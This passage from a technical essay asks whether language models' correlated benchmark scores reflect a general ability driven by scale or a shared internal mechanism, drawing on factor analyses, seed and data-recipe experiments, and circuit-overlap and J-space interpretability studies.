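where τ is the standard deviation of the slope between selections, after an adjustment for estimation error. The effect of instruction tuning on IFEval has a reliability of 0.99, so τ is only about 0.18. The effect on MuSR has a reliability of 0.47, so τ is about 1.1, slightly more than the size of the effect itself. For parameter count and MMLU-Pro, the reliability is 0.57 and τ is about 0.45. An average over 500 selections can still be precise, but the effects on MuSR and MMLU-Pro depend a great deal on which questions the test contains.

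The small slopes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the benchmark factors are poorly measured. On held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, and the factors for IFEval and MATH had 0.68 and 0.62. The other four, including GPQA, had between 0.25 and 0.29. A cause could affect science questions alone, and the GPQA factor might be measured too poorly to show it.

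Near-copies of the same base model add to the uncertainty. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for the contributor who submitted each model, which helps when one person uploads many variants. But different contributors can upload variants of the same base model, and the main regression does not adjust for the base model.

The regression also omits training tokens, data quality and compute. Contributors accounted for 8.6% of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 4.2% for architecture and 1.9% for tuning type. Hardy and colleagues attribute the differences between contributors partly to data and training methods that the leaderboard does not record, and they warn against reading their estimates as causal.

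If such unmeasured causes also act only through the shared ability, they cannot make a pure common pathway fail the test. A genuine failure therefore means that something affects at least one benchmark other than through the shared ability, but it might not be the cause named in the table. For example, instruction-tuned models might come from newer families with different training data, and the data, rather than the tuning, could have changed their MuSR scores.

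The bifactor model's assumptions also favour a general factor. The model does not allow the benchmark factors to correlate, so the general factor has to account for everything that several benchmarks share, including scale and practice with the format. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data.

Part of the bifactor model's good fit came from its flexibility. On the fit measure CFI, a single factor scored 0.76 and the bifactor model scored 0.84. When the questions were shuffled between benchmarks, the bifactor model still scored 0.80, so nearly half of its advantage remained even with meaningless groups. The benchmark factors seem to describe only roughly what the tests have in common beyond the general factor, which makes small slopes on them hard to interpret.

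### Several skills between scale and the benchmarks

A common pathway can also pass through several abilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, from December 2025, gives model i in family l a list of skills:

θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i

Here x_i contains the model's size and training data, β converts these into skills, and α_l is the family's own contribution to each skill. The expected score on benchmark j is

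γ_j + (1 − γ_j) σ(λ_j · θ_i + b_j)

where γ_j is the score from guessing and λ_j lists how much the benchmark depends on each skill. Neither size nor training data has a direct route to any benchmark.

With one skill, this would be the proportionality condition, and adding skills makes it looser but still restrictive. If size and training data act on twelve benchmarks through four skills, their 24 effects depend on only eight numbers once the loadings are known. Researchers could test the framework by adding direct effects on particular benchmarks and checking whether the fit improved. In Kearns's similar model with five capabilities, the fit worsened much more than it should have if size acted only through those capabilities.

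In the framework's estimates, the best division of compute between model size and training data differs by skill. This is evidence against a single ability, because if size and data improved every skill through one quantity, the same division would be best for every skill. However, the result depends on the choice of skills. To identify them, the analyst has to select in advance some benchmarks that each measure only one skill, and a different selection could change the estimates.

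The family contributions could be a second cause. If a family's only advantage were that it used its resources more efficiently, it should be better at each skill in roughly the proportions that extra scale would produce. A family with strong mathematics and ordinary instruction following would not fit this pattern. More specialised training data or a better mechanism for mathematics alone could explain such a family.

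### When one factor affects another

The results so far treat the abilities as if they did not affect one another. In the earlier example of two mechanisms that come to look like one factor, each affected the other, but VanderWeele and Batty show that influence in one direction can be enough. In their model, the levels of the abilities change from one stage to the next according to

η_t = Bη_(t−1) + W_t

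where η_t lists the levels at stage t, B contains the effects of the abilities on themselves and on each other, and W_t contains outside disturbances. With two abilities, and under their assumptions, both factors remain in the final scores only if B is the identity matrix, meaning that each ability keeps its own level and neither affects the other. Otherwise, one factor is enough, or none remains.

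Suppose that a model's comprehension stays constant during training, while its reasoning at each stage is 80% of its previous level plus 20% of its comprehension. If the two start out uncorrelated and vary equally across models, they correlate at 0.49 after two stages, 0.90 after five and 0.99 after ten.

An analyst can mistake two abilities for one well before they converge completely. VanderWeele and Batty point out that analysts often ignore loadings below 0.3, so a report can omit a weak second factor after only a few stages. Before convergence, a model with two correlated factors, where each test loads on one of them, can also fit the scores exactly as well as a model with two uncorrelated factors on which every test loads. An analyst cannot tell which model is right from data collected at a single point in time.

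The proportionality test can separate the two abilities only if the second cause comes late enough. If a developer improves comprehension at the start of training, the gain spreads to reasoning. After ten stages, scores on both abilities will have risen by nearly the same amount, so the change passes the test even though there are two abilities. If the developer improves comprehension only after the last stage, the gain has no time to spread to reasoning, and the change fails the test. Late post-training is therefore a better second cause than the original data mixture.

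The same problem may affect the twin studies. Genes influence development from the beginning, so their effects have years to spread between abilities that support one another. A common pathway model could then fit adults' scores fairly well even if the abilities started out separate.

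## Comparing models of equal scale

Researchers who train their own models can set scale in advance instead of estimating it afterwards. They give every model the same number of parameters and training tokens, and therefore the same compute, and vary something else, such as the random starting weights or the source of the text. They then correlate test scores across the models. Because scale does not vary, errors in measuring it cannot leave a false residual correlation.

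Among models of equal scale, independent circuits should give correlations near zero, or slightly negative ones if the circuits compete for capacity (the capacity model gave −0.10 with ten skills). A shared mechanism should give positive correlations if its quality differs between the models.

Both predictions depend on what the researchers change. If the change leaves the shared mechanism equally good in every model, the correlations will be near zero even though the mechanism exists. The correlations will also be positive without a shared mechanism if the change improves many separate circuits at once.

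### How noise hides a correlation

Models of equal scale often have similar scores, so chance errors can easily hide the real differences between them. If a model answers a share p of a test's n questions correctly, the sampling error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 questions and 60% accuracy, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 1.55 percentage points. Suppose that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, is then

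1² / (1² + 1.55²) ≈ 0.29

If two tests both have this reliability and their errors are independent, the observed correlation is 0.29 times the true one. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15. Researchers would need about 180 models for a correlation of 0.15 to be two standard errors from zero.

A larger battery of tests makes the task much easier. Ten tests form 45 pairs. If the tests are unrelated, the average of the 45 correlations across ten models has a standard error of only 0.05, so an average of 0.15 would be three standard errors from zero.

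The figure of 1.55 points is also too pessimistic, because it includes the luck of getting an easy or difficult set of questions. All the models answer the same questions, so this luck affects them equally. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives the variance that remains if errors on different questions are independent:

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

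Here ε_i is the share of training runs whose model gets question i wrong. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, adds nothing to the chance error. Suppose that all the models answer 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and have an even chance on each of the other 200. The average score is still 60%, but the chance error falls to 0.71 points. The reliability rises to 0.67, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.33.

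Real models show the same difference between the two kinds of error. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for the starting weights. The table compares the standard deviation of the models' final scores with the sampling error from the simple formula, both in percentage points.

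| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
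| MMLU, comparing answer texts | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The differences between seeds include both real differences and chance. On most of these tests, they are smaller than the simple formula predicts for chance alone, so the formula overstates the noise. Any real differences between seeds must therefore be small, especially on HellaSwag.

The two versions of MMLU have the same questions. When the models had to choose a letter, they scored about as well as chance, so the differences between seeds are little evidence of what the models know. For models this weak, researchers should compare the probabilities the models assign to the answer texts.

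Madaan and colleagues want to compare training methods, so they treat any difference between seeds as noise. Researchers who correlate tests across seeds are trying to measure the real part of that difference. A test on which seeds hardly differ is therefore good for comparing training methods but may be useless for studying these correlations.

### Random seeds

Researchers can estimate how much of the difference between seeds is real by splitting a test in half and checking whether the same models do well on both halves. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers with different seeds and tested each on two sets of 5,000 images. After full training, the top quarter on one set did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. The scores on all 10,000 images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but Jordan estimated that the real differences in accuracy had a standard deviation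 of only 0.033 points. The reliability was therefore about 0.05, so two such tests would show a correlation of about 0.05 even if their true correlation were 1.

If language models behave the same way, a near-zero correlation across seeds would show only that training reliably produces equally good models, not that their circuits are separate.

Jordan also found exceptions. After one sixteenth of the full training, real differences between seeds had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Differences were also larger on images unlike those used in training, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points for sketches and 0.034 for ordinary photographs. Language models may resemble these exceptions, because benchmark questions differ from most web text and developers often stop training while a model is still improving.

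*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of language models suitable for this comparison. It adds nine new training runs to the original at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. The random seed changed both the starting weights and how the software shuffled and packed the training text. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

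Only four of the eight tests were easy enough for every size of model to beat guessing. They were ARC Easy and SciQ (both science questions), PIQA, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The main analysis does not report how these tests correlate across seeds, but it includes a figure from which the average correlation can be estimated. Van der Wal and colleagues standardised each test across the ten seeds, averaged each model's four scores, and reported the variance of that average. If the mean correlation between the four tests is r, the variance is

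(1 + 3r) / 4

Unrelated tests would give 0.25. The reported values are all much higher.

| Parameters | Variance of the average score | Implied mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31 million | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 410 million | 0.98 | 0.97 |

If the four tests were unrelated, their mean correlation across ten seeds would have a standard error of about 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The value for the largest models comes mostly from two runs in which the training error suddenly jumped. None of the smaller models had such a jump.

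These correlations count against fully independent circuits, but they are weak evidence for a general ability. Two of the four tests cover science, so they probably share circuits. The calculation also depends on one rounded figure per size and should be checked by testing the released models directly.

Another problem with the smaller models is that their accuracy fell later in training, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the models' small internal representations and the output layer. If this damage was worse for some seeds than for others, all four scores would move together. The output stage would then be a unified mechanism in the sense used here, but perhaps only in very small models. A seed could also make the whole training run more or less successful, and so affect many separate circuits at once.

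### Data recipes

Changing the training text can produce larger differences than changing the seed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. Every fully trained model received 100 tokens per parameter, so models of the same size also had the same compute. Some recipes applied different quality filters to the same web text, some mixed two collections, and some left out one kind of material, such as code or Reddit posts.

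Magnusson and colleagues wanted to find out whether small experiments can identify the best training data. They gave the models ten multiple-choice tests. The ranking of data recipes at 150 million parameters predicted the better of two recipes at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. The paper does not report the correlations between tests across recipes, but the models and results are public, so other researchers can calculate them.

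The same data could also test the effect of seeds better than ten runs of one model. At 1 billion parameters, each recipe has three complete runs, which give two independent differences between seeds, or 50 across all 25 recipes. The models beat guessing on nine of the ten tests. If those nine were unrelated, the average of their 36 pairwise correlations would have a standard error of about 0.02.

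Correlations across recipes are harder to interpret, because cleaner text could improve many separate circuits at once. Several recipes are also variants of the same collection, so the 25 recipes are not independent.

Comparing particular data recipes could be more informative. Dolma, a training dataset, comes in versions with and without code. Because the total number of tokens is fixed, a model trained without code sees more of everything else. If it still scored lower on science or common sense, that would suggest that code helps with those subjects too.

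Noise limits this comparison as well. The standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes on most tests. At that level, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of

√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6

points, so a fall of less than about 3 points on one test would not be convincing.

The ten tests also mainly cover knowledge, reading and common sense, because the models were too weak for ordinary scores on coding and mathematics tests to be useful. Magnusson and colleagues solved this for two coding tests by measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which predicted the better recipe in about 80% of comparisons. The same measure did not help predict accuracy on the two mathematics tests. This probability can also rise because a model has seen more text in the style of the test, even if it is no better at telling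 right answers from wrong ones.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) provides a larger public dataset, with 900,000 results for 375 models on 30 benchmarks. The models range from 60 million to 32 billion parameters, so an analyst would first have to group those of equal scale. The study found that averaging results from several snapshots of a model reduces noise, which would make small correlations easier to detect.

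### Specialised post-training

Researchers can easily hold scale fixed by post-training several copies of one base model. They could train one copy on mathematics, another on code and a third on history, with equal compute, and then give all three copies every test.

Correlating the scores of these copies would be misleading. If each kind of training raised only its own subject, and by the same amount, the three tests would correlate at −0.5 even if the circuits did not compete, because each copy is best at a different subject. It is better to compare each copy with the base model. If mathematics training also raises the coding and history scores, it has transferred to those subjects. If the training acts only through a shared mechanism, the gains should be proportional to the tests' loadings.

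Each kind of training needs several runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implied. Madaan and colleagues found the opposite on most of their tests, perhaps because full training runs, which they studied, are more stable than fine-tuning. Jordan found that fine-tuning can be unstable. Repeatedly fine-tuning BERT, a large language model, produced real differences in accuracy with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a smaller version.

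Models that reason at length before answering add another source of noise, because their answers can change between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two mathematics competitions with only 30 and 40 questions. Averaging 20 attempts would reduce this error to about 1 to 3 points. Researchers who trained and tested each copy only once could easily mistake noise for transfer.

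### When reasoning training sets models apart

Commercial developers have created a less controlled version of this experiment by training some models to produce long chains of reasoning. Krakauer compared models by period and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The mean correlation between the four tests (MMLU, two mathematics tests and one coding test) fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

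In Krakauer's explanation, models improved at everything together while developers mostly increased scale, and reasoning training then gave some models an advantage, particularly on difficult problems. One would expect this if the general factor came largely from scale, while reasoning training improved only some abilities.

The later sample is too small to support this explanation. With only four models, at most three components can explain any variance. If the scores were unrelated random numbers, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, and the second about 30%. In Krakauer's data they explain 64% and about 35% (after rescaling his eigenvalues to add up to the number of tests). He acknowledges that the usual test for the number of components does not work with four models. In his larger samples, the test found no significant second component.

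The middle period, with seven models and a mean correlation of 0.73, adds little evidence. For a single pair of tests, a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 between samples of eight and seven models is less than one standard error.

Krakauer used the same four tests throughout, but newer models scored close to the maximum on some of them, which can weaken the correlations. Harder tests avoid this problem, but fewer models have taken them. Only nine models had results for all six tests in his largest battery.

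Krakauer did not hold scale fixed either. He had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models. Comparing the same base model before and after reasoning training would avoid this problem.

### Claude models and targeted training

Epoch AI's second component may reflect specialisation in a wider range of benchmarks. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or builds a factory in a video game. Its largest negative weights are on tests that involve videos or images and on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

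According to the analysis, this profile may reflect Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar effort there. If so, the benefits of targeted training are at least partly limited to the tasks it targets, which fits separate circuits and the contingent world.

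The second component is only borderline significant when compared with random data. Some of its weights have to be negative because it must be at right angles to the first component, whose listed weights are all positive. The mixed signs therefore do not show that progress in coding harmed mathematics. Claude models could have improved at both subjects, but more at coding.

The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may also have exaggerated the similarity between Claude models. It estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar results, which for a Claude model were probably often other Claude models.

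### Does training in one subject improve others?

Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which Epoch AI treats as stronger evidence for the contingent world. This spending does not rule out transfer between subjects, because a company may want the fastest improvement in one subject even if the training also helps in others.

Hardy and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated with almost no change in the general factor. This suggests limited transfer, but learning to follow instructions may transfer less than learning to reason.

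Even clear transfer between two subjects would not establish a unified mechanism. Mathematics and coding both require a model to track variables and carry out steps in order, so training in one could improve the other through a few shared circuits. Transfer from mathematics to a task with little overlap, such as recalling historical facts, would be better evidence of a unified mechanism, as long as the mathematics training did not also give the model practice with the format of the history test.

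## Looking for a shared mechanism inside a model

Researchers can investigate whether two tasks use the same parts of a network by recording and changing its internal activity. Test scores alone cannot show this. If mathematics and history questions depend on largely separate neurons, a shared internal mechanism is less likely. Even if they depend on the same neurons, the general factor could still come from scale, because those neurons might work equally well in every model.

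A mechanism can be used in every task and still not explain why larger models score higher. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports that sixteen models from eleven families arrange a set of basic contexts, called archetypes, in similar ways. It suggests that archetypes and topics together are the mechanism of the models' intelligence. But it also reports that the smallest models have learned the archetypes as well as the largest have. So even if every task needed the archetypes, they would contribute almost nothing to the difference in scores between small and large models.

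### The mediation test

Suppose that researchers have found a component that many tasks use, and let M be its quality in each model. A mediation test asks whether M screens off scale from the test scores, as a pure common pathway requires. For each test j, the researchers fit the equation

X_j = β_j S + γ_j M + e_j

where S is scale and all the variables have a variance of 1. The number β_j is the effect of scale that does not pass through the component, and γ_j is the effect of the component among models of equal scale. As before, scale also affects the component itself:

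M = aS + u

For every test, β_j is zero if the pathway is purely common, and γ_j is zero if the pathways are independent. In a mixture, the total effect of scale on test j is β_j + aγ_j, of which aγ_j passes through the component.

The table gives the correlations, assuming that scale causes half of the variance in M and that the direct cause of the scores, either M or scale, has an effect of 0.8 on each test.

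| Correlation between | Common pathway | Independent pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and a test | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| M and a test | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Two tests | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Scale and a test, with M fixed | 0 | 0.69 |
| M and a test, with scale fixed | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two tests, with M fixed | 0 | 0.47 |

With 50 unrelated models, these correlations would have standard errors of about 0.15 or less, so researchers could tell 0.69 from zero.

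Under independent pathways, M affects none of the tests but correlates with each at 0.57 because it grows with scale. Many properties of a network also grow with scale. Larger models usually have more layers and more attention heads, so either number would predict test scores fairly well. Until researchers control for scale, a correlation between a component and the scores is weak evidence that the component affects them.

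The result also has to hold for nearly every test. If M screened off scale from mathematics and coding but not from history, the component would be shared by two subjects rather than a unified mechanism.

### How the test can go wrong

Researchers have to measure M without using the tests it is supposed to explain. If they measured M by a model's accuracy on reasoning puzzles, the result would be another test score, and it would correlate with the others for the same reason they correlate with each other. A better measure would come from the network's activity, such as how reliably a component passes on a piece of information.

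Any such measure will contain errors. Let ρ be the share of its variance that reflects the component's true quality, and let b be the true effect of the component on a test. With a pure common pathway, the estimated direct effect of scale is then

ab(1 − ρ) / (1 − a²ρ)

instead of zero. If ρ is 0.7 in the example above, the estimate is 0.26, and two tests still correlate at 0.35 when measured M is fixed. Researchers could wrongly conclude that much of the effect of scale bypasses the component.

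Errors in measuring scale have the opposite effect and can make an irrelevant component look as important as size. Suppose that the pathways are independent, that M depends on effective scale but affects no test, and that parameter count captures half of the variance in effective scale. Parameter count and M then have the same coefficient in the equation, 0.38.

Cleaner training data could also improve the component and many separate circuits at once, which would make M predict the scores among models of equal scale. The most convincing check would be to improve the component in copies of one model, changing nothing else, and see whether all the scores rise in proportion to their loadings.

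### How researchers identify a circuit

Researchers have to find a component before they can measure its quality. They usually treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges carry signals between them. They then pair each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They run the model on the first prompt but replace one edge's signal with its signal from the altered prompt. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "is", that edge matters for the task.

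A model has too many edges to test individually, so most studies estimate each effect with a linear approximation:

effect ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇m

Here z and z′ are the activity of the sending node on the original and altered prompts, m is the model's preference for the right answer, and ∇m is how strongly m responds to changes in the receiving node's input. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages ∇m over several points between the two prompts.

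The edges with the largest effects form the circuit. To check that it is sufficient, researchers let only its edges carry signals from the original prompt and calculate its faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

The whole model scores m on the original prompt and m₀ on the altered one, and m_C is the score with only the circuit intact. If m = 0.8, m₀ = −0.6 and m_C = 0.6, then F = (m_C − m₀)/(m − m₀) = 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* set the threshold for a circuit at 0.85.

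The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both, divided by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 200 have an overlap of 200/1,800, or 0.11. Some overlap occurs by chance. If each circuit contains a randomly chosen fraction q of the network's edges, the expected overlap is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.01 when q is 2% and 0.14 when q is 25%.

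### Which tasks share circuits

Early results suggested that different tasks share much of the same mechanism. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how GPT-2 Medium works out who receives an object in a sentence about two people, and how it names the colour of an object from a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. However, both tasks require the model to pick the right item from the prompt and ignore the others, so they are much more alike than arithmetic and history.

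Later studies compared a wider range of tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* covered ten tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested grammar or word meaning, and the others included keeping track of objects and recalling capital cities. The median overlap between circuits was 0.11. This is well above chance, since the average circuit for a task contained at most 3% of the edges, but far below what a common circuit would produce. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country from its capital had an overlap of only 0.43.

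The same study ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when both tasks were grammar or word tasks, 0.14 when neither was, and 0.05 or less when only one was. These low values are evidence against a unified mechanism, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a circuit has to be a complete path from the prompt to the answer. One missing specialised link could ruin its performance even if the rest of the path were shared.

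Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) varied the wording and the task separately in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters (*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*). The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit to write the same expression out in words without calculating it. The circuits for arithmetic and language were also largely separate, even when the model only had to find which part of an expression to calculate first, a task that resembles finding the structure of a sentence.

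*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. In the models, tasks relied on overlapping neurons when they use the same brain network in people, and on different neurons when they don't. This suggests that groups of related tasks share mechanisms, rather than all tasks sharing one mechanism or each test having its own circuit. If the quality of each group of neurons varied partly independently of scale, residual correlations should be higher within domains than between them.

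*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more sharing in models that rate the quality of text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two rating tasks shared about half or more of their components. But these tasks all require a judgement, so the result may not extend to recalling facts or solving equations.

### How far to trust the overlap figures

The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. When they applied one method, EAP-IG, to two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56. These circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. At the level of single neurons, almost no tasks overlapped except two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

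In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the average overlap between circuits for variants of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. An overlap of 0.11 between different tasks therefore looks less extreme than it would if variants of the same task always had an overlap of 1.

A model may also have several circuits that are each sufficient for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports pairs of such circuits that shared 49% to 67% of their nodes but only 4% to 6% of their edges. The node overlap is weak evidence of similarity by itself, because large circuits share many nodes by chance. In the task about who receives an object, the two circuits contained 68% and 73% of all the nodes, so random selections of the same sizes would have shared 54% of their nodes, compared with the observed 64%. Since circuits for the same task can share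 so few edges, two tasks can have different measured circuits without needing different mechanisms.

### Specialised components

Individual components give further evidence of specialisation. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how models choose between one, two, three and four closing parentheses. Most of the attention heads and neurons that reached 70% accuracy did so for only one of the four cases, and fewer did so for several. *K-MSHC* (2025) found a similar mixture in Gemma-9B. The attention heads for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% when the analysis included weaker heads, but the most important heads for checking sums and for solving word problems were largely distinct.

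In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, so tokens from two subjects could go to different experts. But those tokens would still pass through the same attention layers, and an expert might specialise in a type of word or punctuation instead of a subject. Damaging or compressing a model can show which abilities depend on a part of it, but changes to one model cannot show whether that part explains differences between models.

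### Arithmetic circuits and differences between models

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did part of a mediation test in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They related a property of circuits to scores across 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models added and subtracted numbers written as digits or as words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish words and 7% with Italian words.

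For each model, de Varda and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most for problems written in digits (the digit circuit), and did the same for problems written in each language. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant.

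These correlations are not adjusted for model size. If size correlated at 0.75 with both overlap and English accuracy, for instance, controlling for it would reduce the correlation from 0.75 to

(0.75 − 0.75²) / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.43

which could easily arise by chance among 13 models. The circuit also supports only one skill, so even a clear result would not explain a general factor.

Comparing problems within a single model holds scale constant. In 12 of the 13 models, the digit circuit contributed more to English problems that the model solved than to those it got wrong, with a median correlation of 0.38 among those 12. When the circuit contributed little, the model almost always failed. Difficulty could explain part of this pattern, if harder problems engage the circuit less and also cause more errors for other reasons.

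*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found a small group of neurons that models use for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between these three forms was greatest among the most important neurons and fell when the analysis added less important ones. Such a group could make mathematics and coding scores correlate among models of equal scale, but it probably would not affect history scores.

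### The global workspace as a candidate

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a better candidate for a unified mechanism. According to global workspace theory, the human brain has many specialised processes that exchange information through a shared space of limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

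The Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the network's internal activity. Shifting the activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce the word now or later. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the network's activity. The J-space consists of combinations of a few such directions.

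The J-space carries intermediate steps that the model does not write down. When Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space before the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Other experiments suggested that several circuits read the same representation. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such replacements, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

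The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers and tested the model on fourteen tasks. Scores on multistep reasoning, translation, summarization and analogies fell well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on MMLU, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage barely changed.

The MMLU result is strong evidence against the J-space being the source of the general factor, because nine of the twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's battery came from MMLU. If a model can answer these questions with much of its J-space removed, differences in J-space quality probably explain little of the variation in scores between models. The evidence is not conclusive, because the removal spared words that the model was already likely to say next, and the lens mostly misses concepts that need more than one token.

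The J-space may also matter less when a model reasons in writing. Removing it harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on grade-school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

The method could also make the J-space look more general than it is. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay similar across token positions and are consistent across contexts. The lens is therefore likely to pick out widely usable representations, whether or not they belong to one mechanism. Ostrow takes no position on whether these properties indicate a global workspace.

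Comparisons between models are still limited. On questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step changed the answer as expected in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The J-space may work better in the larger models, or the lens may describe Haiku's J-space less accurately. Three models are too few to relate the difference to a general factor.

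*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared many more J-spaces, including those of 23 language models from five families. It measured how similarly two models arrange 1,456 words, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score about 0 and matching ones score 1. In late layers, models from different families averaged 0.78. Similarity increased with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. But two models can have similar J-spaces that both work badly, so similarity does not measure M. It would also poorly explain score differences among models above 1 billion parameters, where it hardly changes with size.

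To test whether the J-space mediates the effect of scale, researchers would need to measure its quality in dozens of models whose training compute is known. One possible measure is the number of unrelated concepts it can hold at once, which they could estimate without scoring any answers. If the J-space were the source of the general factor, scale should no longer predict scores on either MMLU or multistep reasoning once this measure is held constant. The removal experiment suggests that the measure would explain more of scale's relationship with multistep reasoning than of its relationship with MMLU.
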